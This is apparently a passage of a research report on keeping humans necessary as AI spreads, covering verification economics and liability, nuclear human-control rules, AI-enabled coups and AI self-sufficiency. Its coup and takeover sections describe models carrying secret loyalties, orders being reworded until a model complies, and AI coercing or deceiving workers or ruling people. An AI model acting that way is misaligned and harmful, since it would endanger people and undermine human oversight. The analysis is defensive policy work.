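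Who bears the loss is equally unclear. If an agent mostly damages its owner's files, b is close to 1 and the firm already has good reason to be careful. If the damage falls on strangers, b is close to zero, and even a monopolist automates too much. An agreement among all the firms in an industry would then protect the firms from each other but not protect the strangers. The loss of political influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear is an extreme case, because everyone would bear it and no tax authority could price it.

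### Cheap work and expensive checking

Safety is the main subject of Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and data grow, while the cost of checking the result depends on people:

cost of checking = wage × time until errors show / experience

The time it takes for an outcome to become known matters because whoever signs off on the work remains responsible until then. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a problem without waiting for it to appear.

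A company automates a task when AI is cheaper than a worker, and it pays for a human check only when the check costs less than its verification budget. Cheaper computing lets companies automate more tasks but does not make those tasks easier for a person to check. Catalini and colleagues use the term "runaway risk zone" for tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, often in junior posts, and those are the posts that AI replaces first. In a simple version of the model, experience settles at

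(time spent on ordinary work + time spent on practice) / share of experience lost each year

Suppose people spend half their time on ordinary work and lose 10% of their experience a year, so their experience settles at 5. If AI takes over half of that work, experience eventually falls to 2.5, and the cost of checking doubles. For a task with a wage of 1 and a delay of 1, the cost rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A company willing to pay 0.3 stops checking after about 11 years. Until then, it sees lower wage bills and no obvious harm.

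As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fall suggests that junior jobs are disappearing, but it cannot show that the next generation will check work badly. The medical studies of deskilling do not show this conclusively either.

Experts also help to train their replacements. Their corrections to an AI system can become training data, and an expert who refuses to give them achieves little if another will do it for the fee. The payment clerk who writes down a reason for each difficult decision is producing the examples her company needs to automate those decisions. Once it has automated them, the company no longer needs her judgement, even if the bank still requires her key. Ordinary use can therefore weaken a dependence on people that someone deliberately made hard to remove.

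Under these conditions, it is rational for a company to deploy AI without checking its work, because it weighs the cost of checking against only the damage it would have to pay for. Suppose agents perform 1,000 tasks, people check 600, and 5% of the unchecked tasks go against what the user wanted. That leaves 20 bad results. If the agents perform 10,000 tasks and people still check 600, there are 470 bad results.

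The argument is theoretical, and part of it is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count any check reducible to a measurable test as ordinary execution, which machines can take over. Human checking is whatever is left, so it remains the bottleneck however small it gets. They also assume that an AI checking another AI will share its blind spots and give false confidence. Shi and colleagues give this some support, finding that two AI models' mistakes overlap more than those of people and AI. But the model assumes that the human checker is an attentive expert, which is often untrue of the people who approve AI work in practice.

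### Making the company pay for its errors

Catalini and colleagues would make companies liable for the harm their agents cause, which raises the amount that a company is willing to spend on checking. A company will pay for a check if

q × p × D × b > cost of the check

where p is the chance of an error, D is the damage it does, q is the share of errors the check catches, and b is the share of the damage the company pays for.

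Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and does $20,000 of damage, an average of $20 per payment. A careful check costs $5 per payment and catches 80% of errors, so it prevents an average of $16 of damage. A company that bears only a tenth of the damage would spend $5 to save itself $1.60, so it doesn't check. If a law required a clerk to approve every payment, the company would buy the cheapest approval that satisfies the law, perhaps a 50-cent glance that catches 14% of errors. If the company were instead liable for all the damage, it would gain $2.30 per payment from the glance and $11 from the careful check, so it would choose the careful check without an inspector watching the clerk.

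However, liability does not favour people over machines. Suppose an automated check costs ten cents and catches 89% of the errors. The errors it misses cause $2.20 of damage on average, of which a careful clerk might prevent $1.76. She still costs $5, so the company lets her go. Under liability, a company keeps her only while she prevents more damage than she costs, and the cost of keeping a person attentive rises as errors become rarer. Liability can therefore preserve useful human checking, but it does not protect a person whose only contribution is the power to refuse.

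Liability also fails when the company cannot pay. A firm worth $1 million has little reason to worry about the difference between $10 million and $100 million of damage, and a firm that will have closed before the harm appears has no reason to worry about it. Catalini and colleagues therefore suggest compulsory insurance or financial reserves in proportion to an agent's scale and potential harm. To set prices, insurers would need standard incident reports and records of what agents did. Catalini and colleagues concede that even then, private insurers may be unable to cover the worst harms from very capable systems.

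Their other remedies lower the cost of checking. They want governments to fund shared test collections and tools that show how AI systems reach their results. A company that paid for these would also help its rivals, so the market supplies too few. If a publicly funded, shared library of known frauds cut the cost of the clerk's careful check from $5 to $1.50, the $1.76 of damage she prevents would justify employing her again alongside the automated check.

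Governments could also pay for simulated practice to replace the experience that junior posts used to provide. In the earlier example, people would have to spend a quarter of their time on it to keep experience at 5. As with doctors' practice without AI, employers are unlikely to pay for training that may benefit a rival. Catalini and colleagues also point out that if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, a machine can learn the task from it too. Simulators will therefore be least complete for the unfamiliar problems on which human judgement matters most.

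### Rivals in other countries

Both proposals are harder to apply when some competitors are abroad. Suppose three of the five firms are in a country that charges the tax of 0.28 and returns the money to them. They automate 35% of their tasks, while the two foreign firms stay at 63%. The three taxed firms gain 0.022 per task, the same as with no tax anywhere, but the foreign firms' gain rises from 0.022 to 0.081. If only two firms were taxed, they would be worse off than without the tax. Real taxed firms would probably do worse still, because the model assumes that all five firms keep equal market shares. In practice, a foreign firm with lower costs could take customers from the others.

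Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and they suggest either international coordination or an import charge like those used in carbon policy. But Karplus (2026), in *Environmental Ambition and Economic Protectionism*, found that a border charge based on emission rates passed on only 36% of the effective carbon price in a model of the global steel industry. An automation charge would probably be harder to administer, because customs officers would have to find out how much of a foreign company's software or legal advice came from people.

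Liability is easier to apply to foreign firms, because a country can hold anyone who sells there responsible for harm done there and require proof of insurance before they sell. The country's own exporters would still face less careful rivals in other markets. Catalini and colleagues hope that strict rules would give a country a commercial advantage by earning it a reputation for trustworthy AI, but that works only if buyers can recognise better checking and will pay for it. Services that customers must use locally are less exposed to foreign rivals. For example, few patients would go to a country with looser rules for a colonoscopy.

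### Customers who want a person

Competition can also keep people in work if customers prefer products that people made or approved. Catalini and colleagues expect products with a credible "human-made" or "human-approved" label to sell for more as machine output becomes abundant, but this is a theoretical prediction, and they do not measure the premium.

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, such a premium would reduce the saving from automation. If customers paid 0.20 more for a task done by a person, five firms would automate 43% of tasks instead of 63%. The joint optimum would also fall, from 35% to 15%, so the firms would still exceed it by 28 percentage points. They would automate nothing only if the premium were at least 0.63. Some diners may pay that much for a waiter, but hardly anyone would pay it to have a person calculate their electricity bill.

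A label certifying human approval also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the work. A cryptographic record can prove that the clerk's key approved a payment, but not that she read the invoice. If customers pay extra for the approval alone, a company can earn the premium with a clerk who approves payments without reading the invoices. The company has a reason to make her read them only if it must also pay when an approval turns out to be wrong.

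## People whose consent is needed to use force: nuclear launch and the risk of coups

A modern American nuclear warhead contains an electrical lock that opens only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, explains that the weapon may not store this pattern, so a person has to enter it. A computer could supply the pattern just as well, but engineers deliberately made the weapon depend on a person so that it never detonates unless somebody intends it to.

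Some researchers now want safeguards against leaders who might use machines in place of soldiers and officials to seize power. This is a harder problem than controlling nuclear launches, because launch procedures restrain everyone below the president, while a safeguard against coups may have to restrain the leader.

### The two-person rule

Nobody in the US armed forces may be alone with a nuclear weapon. The two-person rule requires at least two people who have passed a reliability screening, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other makes a mistake or does something unauthorised. Launch crews follow the same principle. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers check the code in a launch order against a sealed copy kept in a safe with two locks. They then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another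 control centre has to do the same. The crews also need a launch code from outside, so they cannot fire the missiles on their own even if they all agree.

Two-person control began as a way to protect money and valuables, according to Robert Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), a history from Sandia National Laboratories. The earliest nuclear document he found dates from 1962, when President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out four aims for coded locks on weapons held by NATO forces. The locks should stop a lone "psychotic", preserve American legal and political control, prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, and make the weapons useless to any group or foreign power that seized them.

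Some of these locks split the code between two people, who each set half. As late as 1987, submarine missiles had no code locks, because a launch needed the cooperation of so many sailors. The whole crew heard that a launch order had arrived, and two teams of officers checked the order.

Requiring a second person protects against one dangerous or careless colleague, but much less against a threat to both. Pedersen describes a 1983 robbery near Heathrow Airport in which robbers poured flammable liquid over the two guards who could open the vault, and left with three tons of gold. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland held relatives of two bank officials hostage. Both officials had vault keys, and they helped the gang steal £26.5 million.

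The rule also gives a launch crew no say in whether a launch is wise. Only the president can authorise one, and the crew checks only that the order is genuine. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering in 1975 after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Several control centres can send the launch command to the same missiles, so a launch can go ahead even if one crew refuses. In Emerson's terms, each officer has little leverage because the president can turn to others. Insiders sum up the aim as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders it and never otherwise. A crew that might refuse a valid order would undermine the "always" requirement.

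### What the United States and China have promised

Section 1638 of the *FY2025 NDAA*, the annual US defence act that became law in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It covers how weapons function, the checks that an order comes from the proper authority, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

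The section sets no penalty and names no official to enforce it. It protects people's role in carrying out the president's decision but does not limit how much AI may influence the decision itself. In it, Congress also endorsed the careful use of AI to make early-warning networks more secure and military planning more efficient.

A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, according to the newspaper Dawn. The commitment is one sentence long, and it doesn't define human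 control or include any means of checking it.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call China's agreement a valuable first step. They also report that nuclear AI is a low priority at the Pentagon for now. The department is using AI to help protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, other operations and office work. For example, it used AI to support planning and intelligence analysis for operations in Iran.

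Arms control groups are more worried. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before anyone has built safety frameworks to manage the consequences, and calls for reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must now turn the broad principle of human control into working safeguards. For example, an agreement might require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before a leader may respond.

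### Warning time and the fear of a first strike

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. Each country fears that a first strike would destroy its missiles or kill the leaders who could order a reply, so both keep some missiles ready to launch within 15 minutes. Once officers have confirmed a warning and reached the president, only a few minutes may remain to decide, so it is valuable to speed up any step with a machine.

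Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. But even an excellent system gives mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system never misses an attack, attacks come once in a thousand years on average, and false alarms come once in ten. Only about 1% of its alarms are then real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9% would be real. A president who trusted the improved system could be more likely to launch by mistake than one who doubted the old system.

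In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more missiles. He was right, but he could not be sure at the time, and a different officer might have passed the warning on.

Governments have found ways to survive a first strike without letting machines decide whether to launch. Submarines are hard to find, so a country that has them can wait and still retaliate. American presidents from Eisenhower to at least Carter also gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, which the government officially revealed only in 1998. Advance authority makes it harder to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war.

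The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which entered service in the 1980s. According to former Soviet officers, designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership did not adopt it. In the version they describe, senior officials had to switch the system on during a crisis. If it then detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost communication with the General Staff, the power to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles, which by some accounts would launch without any action by their own crews.

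Perimeter thus needed human consent twice, once to switch it on and once in the bunker. It may have reduced the pressure to launch in haste, because a leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait. But the officers in the bunker would have had little information except the machine's report. Outsiders cannot confirm how the Russian system works today.

### How machines could make a coup easier

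In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse an order, resign or warn somebody. Military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. The danger here is that one person or a small group seizes power quickly and on purpose, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will slowly lose interest in citizens whose work they no longer need.

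The three researchers describe AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. A head of state could openly insist that these robots obey him as commander-in-chief. If the robots were trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which takes priority, some would carry out illegal orders.

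The loyalty could also be secret. An executive at an AI company might tell its systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until the army bought a compromised version. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves, then use them to hack the army's robots or to build weapons in factories with no workers to raise the alarm.

Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so a plotter would not need to control the whole army. Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 officers, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will report it. Real plotters lower this risk by choosing their allies carefully, but a leader whose robots obey him does not have to approach any officers.

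Forethought gives no probability for such a coup, and its argument depends on AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. Most of the military routes also require armed forces to deploy fully autonomous weapons widely. Officers have good reason to oppose a chain of command that puts one person in control of everything, but the researchers expect competition between countries to push armies towards automation anyway. They also think a war or emergency could lead a government to skip the safeguards.

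### What Forethought recommends

For AI developers, Forethought recommends six measures:

- Write rules against helping with coups into model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into the terms of service for government contracts. AI systems should follow the law, and those that do AI research should refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties.
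- Make models follow their specs more reliably, including by having several independent groups test them with hostile requests.
- Audit models for secret loyalties by examining the models, their training data and the code that trained them.
- Maintain security that prevents even senior executives from inserting secret loyalties or gaining unauthorised access to models without guardrails.
- Share information about what models can do, what their specs contain and how the company uses its computing power.
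- Share the capabilities themselves with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access.

It recommends four measures for governments:

- Require developers to take the steps above, through procurement, regulation and legislation.
- Oversee the leading AI projects more closely, and build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature.
- Set rules for legitimate use. Government AI should not serve partisan interests, military AI should come from several providers, and no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.
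- Protect any plan for one centralised AI project against coups, and avoid centralisation altogether unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

All of this should be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. None of it requires an army to keep human infantry, but some of the detailed proposals keep people necessary higher up the chain of command. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could direct a large force only through human subordinates. Alternatively, a large force could act as one but need several people to approve its orders. Bigger changes in strategy would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Autonomous weapons should also have an off-switch that people control remotely and that does not depend on the AI's behaviour.

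The researchers suggest more tentatively that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. If people staged an armed revolt, only human soldiers would be allowed to fight them. This would keep soldiers' consent necessary for a coup, while still letting the army use machines against foreign invaders.

### AI that refuses

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Like Forethought, it argues that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to help them, and that AI could remove this check by doing the work instead. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break competition law. Claude should refuse even if the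 request comes from Anthropic.

The constitution calls for limited resistance. Askell and colleagues do not want Claude to obey blindly or to undermine appropriate human oversight, for example by resisting an instruction to stop. Claude may decline to take part in a coup, but it may not go further, as a loyal general could by sending troops to arrest the plotters.

Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A model that controlled weapons would presumably be specialised, so the army might have to negotiate the same refusals separately. Anthropic also expects to revise the document and admits that Claude's behaviour may depart from it.

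### Who could remove each safeguard

A government that wanted to replace its soldiers would need years, factories and a large budget that legislators would have to approve, and the soldiers would notice. But whoever trains an AI model can change every copy of it with one update. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training and saving it in several safe places, so that regular checks can detect later tampering. These checks would not detect a loyalty that the model acquired during training.

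Human loyalty can also change. A ruler can promote supporters, dismiss doubters and recruit from groups that depend on his favour. But he has to win over or replace people one at a time, and those he dismisses can tell others what he is doing.

If a company decides which orders its model will refuse, it gains some power over the army that uses the model. A democratic government could fairly object that voters never chose the company. Forethought proposes writing the rules into contracts that neither side can change alone, and showing the model spec to legislators from all major parties. That would give the company less power, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a legitimate order.

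A refusal also matters only if the leader cannot find somebody more obedient. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed and imprisoned him, and other officers led the troops in. When plotters tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The plotters had no reliable replacement, and the coup collapsed within days. Like Xu's refusal, an AI model's refusal would not stop a government that can buy another model that obeys.

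This complicates the advice to use several providers. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of an army's robots, and each company's systems have a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. If a coup needs three quarters of the robots, the chance that enough of them are compromised is about one in 2,000. If one quarter is enough, the chance is 18.5%, compared with 5% if a single company had supplied them all. Using several providers therefore helps only if the remaining robots can stop the compromised ones.

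### How human and machine refusal fail

Human soldiers have a poor record as a safeguard. Forethought notes that there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all without AI soldiers. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary citizens killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, although a helicopter crew under Hugh Thompson landed and saved some of the victims. A machine that reliably obeyed the laws of war would have refused to take part in these massacres, and it would not kill out of fear or revenge.

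The number of successful coups is a serious objection to treating human soldiers as the safer choice, because it shows that soldiers cannot be relied on to refuse. It leaves out the leaders who gave up on a coup because they expected their soldiers to refuse, but a country with a history of military coups might still be safer with machines that obeyed the law. However, a ruler who plans a massacre has little reason to buy such machines, or to leave them unaltered.

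Machines also tend to fail together, because 10,000 robots that run the same model share its weaknesses, while an army contains many people with different views. A leader could ask an AI adviser to rewrite an illegal order until the robots' model accepted it. If the model has a 99% chance of refusing each version, independently of the others, it has about a 40% chance of accepting at least one of 50. A colonel who received 50 versions of the same order would become suspicious. For similar reasons, Forethought wants developers to keep and review records of how people use their models, and wants the models to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

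The law can also be unclear, especially when two officials both claim to be in command. Forethought considers three ways for AI to interpret its rules and finds a danger in each:

- It could follow what the author of the rules intended, but the author might have intentions that nobody else can see.
- It could predict how a committee or court would decide, but then the committee could stage a coup.
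- It could judge the text for itself, but then it might accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

The researchers' firmest advice is to test models on as many unusual cases as possible, including absurd ones.

A power grab may be legal. In March 1933 the German parliament, under intimidation, passed a law that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent. A machine trained only to obey the law might have gone along with much of what followed, as most German officials did. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer good judgement to strict rules, which could help a model recognise a legal power grab. But judgement is harder to predict, and an army needs to know in advance which orders its weapons will carry out.

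### The cost in speed and lives

More people die when armies use human soldiers for jobs that robots could do. Keeping people involved can also slow a military's response. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for anyone to consider whether an order is lawful. A country that insisted on human infantry and human approval of every shot could lose a war to one that did not.

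Requiring human consent to move large forces would burden an army much less. Suppose an army has 10,000 robots in groups of 50, each under a junior officer. It needs 200 officers, who can work far from the fighting. The robots could defend themselves without asking anyone, but a general who wanted to send 1,000 of them to the capital would have to persuade 20 officers. Waiting ten minutes for approval hardly matters when the movement takes hours. Requests for approval would have to be rare, or the officers might stop reading them, as users of coding agents did.

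An AI can refuse an unlawful order quickly and without putting soldiers at risk, but it could also mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one. If it refused an order to defend a town, people could die while officers tried to correct it. After a few such mistakes, commanders would have a strong reason to demand a more obedient model.

The army could combine human consent with automatic refusal, as American nuclear weapons already do. According to the Department of Defense, some of these weapons have a system that destroys critical parts when it senses tampering, without waiting for a person, although no modern warhead can arm itself without a human signal. Robots could reject an unlawful order automatically but need several officers' approval before a major operation. A coup plotter would then have to corrupt both the model and the officers.

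### Why launch decisions may be easier to protect

Leaders have selfish reasons to keep people in control of nuclear launch. A president who requires human action at each step is less likely to lose control of the weapons to a subordinate, a hacker or a faulty computer. Leaders also benefit when their nuclear rivals keep people in control. An accidental Chinese launch could kill millions of Americans and provoke a reply that killed millions of Chinese, so both governments are safer if neither leaves the decision to a machine. By contrast, a president who wants more power gains by removing soldiers' freedom to refuse orders.

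Human control of nuclear launch also places little burden on a country. It requires relatively few people, and no government has decided to use nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A country with submarines at sea can take several extra minutes to decide and still retaliate. But on a battlefield, human control delays every attack, and each side gains by being faster whatever the other does, much like the firms that automate too much. Jamming adds to the pressure to automate, since a drone that has lost contact with its operator is useless unless it can continue alone.

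Human control is also easier to define for a nuclear launch than for a battlefield weapon. In a launch, somebody gives the order and somebody turns a key. On a battlefield, a person might choose each target, choose an area and let the weapon find targets there, or only decide when to switch the weapon on. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack.

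An inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether an officer or a program would send the launch order. Governments can still refrain from automating that decision as long as each has its own reasons to keep people in control. Those reasons would weaken if better sensors made submarines easy to find, because a country that could no longer count on retaliating after an attack would again have to decide within minutes whether to launch.

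## AI's dependence on human-run industry

A leader who replaced his soldiers with robots would still need people to make the robots' chips and keep the power on. An AI system that acted against everyone's wishes would also need them. Miners, electricians and chip engineers might therefore give humanity some leverage over AI, as long as AI cannot do their jobs.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR tries to define the point at which this leverage would end. Cotra imagines that every human suddenly dies, and calls an AI population self-sufficient if it and its machines could still keep making more copies of it indefinitely.

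Without people to run power stations and replace the parts that break, today's AI would soon lose its electricity. Its chips would also wear out, after about five to seven years according to the research group AI Impacts. To make more, robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for them. Only a few companies can carry out each step of chip making. AI could put off some of this work by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but Cotra expects those improvements to run out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the dependence would also shrink if capable AI came to need much less hardware.

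If the people operating the power stations died, an AI that knew how to do their work might not be able to build the necessary robots in time. Cotra expects commercial pressure to close this gap between AI's ability to do such work and its actual use within a couple of years of the technology becoming good enough.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds in an industry's independence from people. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without people, parity when removing the AI would hurt output more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output. No major industry has reached even adequacy. Farms have far more machinery than they had a thousand years ago, but none of it would run without people. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and may already be there. Chip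 and power production will take longer, because AI needs robots in many places to do it.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years and gave 50 years as his median. He also saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

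Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra mostly blames their software. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so a sufficiently capable AI would have bodies to operate. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which cannot match a person's sense of touch or fine control. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) supports Cotra to some extent, since it predicts that the speed of progress will depend on good training data. But one argument raised in the debate was that robots lack the sensors to collect such data about touch.

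Repair is Lee's other main concern. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a person can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he saw simple delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Their maker has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere.

Cotra and Lee also differ on how many robots AI would need. Cotra speaks of millions, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoids this year and double production every year. After ten years they will have made about 20 million, enough for Cotra's estimate but not Lee's. If production doubles only every two years, the total will be about one million. Both totals assume that no robot wears out, which Lee would dispute. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025),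 a rough research note, estimates that robots building other robots could at first double in number in about a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Much of the knowledge needed to make chips exists only in workers' heads. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on what these workers know, and that a more intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment. She also thinks AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he expects it to take decades.

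Over the next two or three years, Cotra would watch the quality of robotic hands, the number of humanoids produced, and progress in software that can control a robot in unfamiliar situations. If that software stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easily people can repair them. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person, so rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest to him that people will remain essential. Cotra, however, would count any automation of the supply chain as progress towards self-sufficiency. She would most like a map of the whole chain showing which steps people still do. Without one, she can only guess that today's AI needs tens of millions of people.

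### Whether AI would be harming itself

The hope that this dependence will protect people dates back to at least 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they could not exist without them (quoted in Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*). AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also kill itself, because it would lose its supply of power and chips. The AI could not be sure of surviving alone until it had tested whether it could run the supply chain, and people would notice it making its own chips much more easily than lying about its goals. According to the news site The Sociable, a RAND study of extinction risk also lists survival without human maintainers among four things an AI would need in order to wipe people out.

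The argument gives a cautious AI a good reason not to kill everyone now, but gives little reason to one that does not plan ahead or care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts this but replies that an AI without long-term goals also has less reason to seize control of everything. That is somewhat reassuring, although such an AI could still do terrible damage during a short task. A reckless AI might also gamble on surviving without a complete supply chain. With solar panels, a few robots and the chips people left behind, a small population of AIs might last for years while learning to make new chips.

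Patience doesn't guarantee good treatment either. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that a patient AI with no concern for people would rule them like a rational autocrat, taking some of what they produce but leaving them a reason to produce more. Suppose the AI could either seize everything people make this year, after which they would make nothing, or take 40% every year. Taking 40% is better for the AI if it values each year's goods at more than 60% of the previous year's. People would survive, but they would lose 40% of their output to a ruler they couldn't remove. The argument assumes that the AI wants something people make, so it fails once the AI can make everything it wants without them.

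An AI could also get human labour by deceiving or threatening people, as Cotra acknowledges. Forethought expects a period in which AI directs human workers through phones with cameras and microphones, because it thinks machines will master planning before physical work. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, though he hopes people would refuse. Well-paid workers might see no reason to refuse, especially if they did not know what their work was for. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI already in control could order some people to kill others and would not need to hurry.

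If AI needs 40 million people, it needs only about half a percent of humanity. Lee points out that these people work all over the world, since a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile, which makes them harder to control than a single group. But Cotra warns that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing helpers might be enough. Mohseni (2026) shows in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that even essential work gives people little leverage if AI can get it from any of several similar groups. Each group can then demand no more than it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as advanced chips, could do well while everyone else lost out.

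### How protection can end early

Dependence can stop protecting people before AI becomes self-sufficient. In Mohseni's model, θ is the fraction of its full productivity that AI would keep without people. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 1 − θ of all resources to keep them working. If people need a share x of resources to be as well off as they were before AI, a deal can benefit both sides only while

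θ < 1 − x

assuming that x is also enough to keep them working. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of them. Once AI could manage 80% of its output alone, it would no longer offer them that fifth, although it still needed them for the rest. People could end up worse off even before that point, because an AI with a strong bargaining position would pay only enough to keep the work going.

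Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If new tasks for people kept appearing, AI's dependence on people might never end.

Lo and Zhao reach a similar result without assuming that AI plans or bargains. In their model, the AI systems that spread fastest become most common. Helping people slows a system's spread, but people may restore helpful systems first after a failure that hits many at once. Suppose such a failure has a 2% chance of happening in each generation of AI, and helping cuts a system's normal growth by 10%. If people restore only helpful systems, and AI cannot restore itself, selection favours systems that help 20% of the time. Once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours no help at all. Even if AI depends entirely on people for restoration, selection favours helping only if people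 correctly judge which systems are helpful at least about 86% of the time.

AI Impacts hoped that people would notice an AI testing its ability to live without them. But companies will probably do much of that testing themselves. If a chip maker automates a factory to increase production, AI gains experience running it, and nobody has a particular reason to treat this as a warning.

### Proposals to keep AI dependent

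Very few people have proposed deliberately keeping AI dependent on human labour. Most proposals about chips and robots limit how many exist or who controls them. For example, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists ways to inspect chip factories, cap their output or verify that they have shut down, but a factory with no workers could pass every inspection. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which would remove the benefits of advanced AI along with its dangers.

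Under *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, participating countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones and let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critical response that quotes the plan, the United States could have at most 80 million robots in 2032, and each would need a permit costing about $200,000. The critic expects the robot limit to slow economic growth significantly and to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The limit would also do little to keep people necessary. Forethought estimates that a fully capable humanoid could do $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so a $100,000 robot with a $200,000 permit would pay for itself in 15 months.

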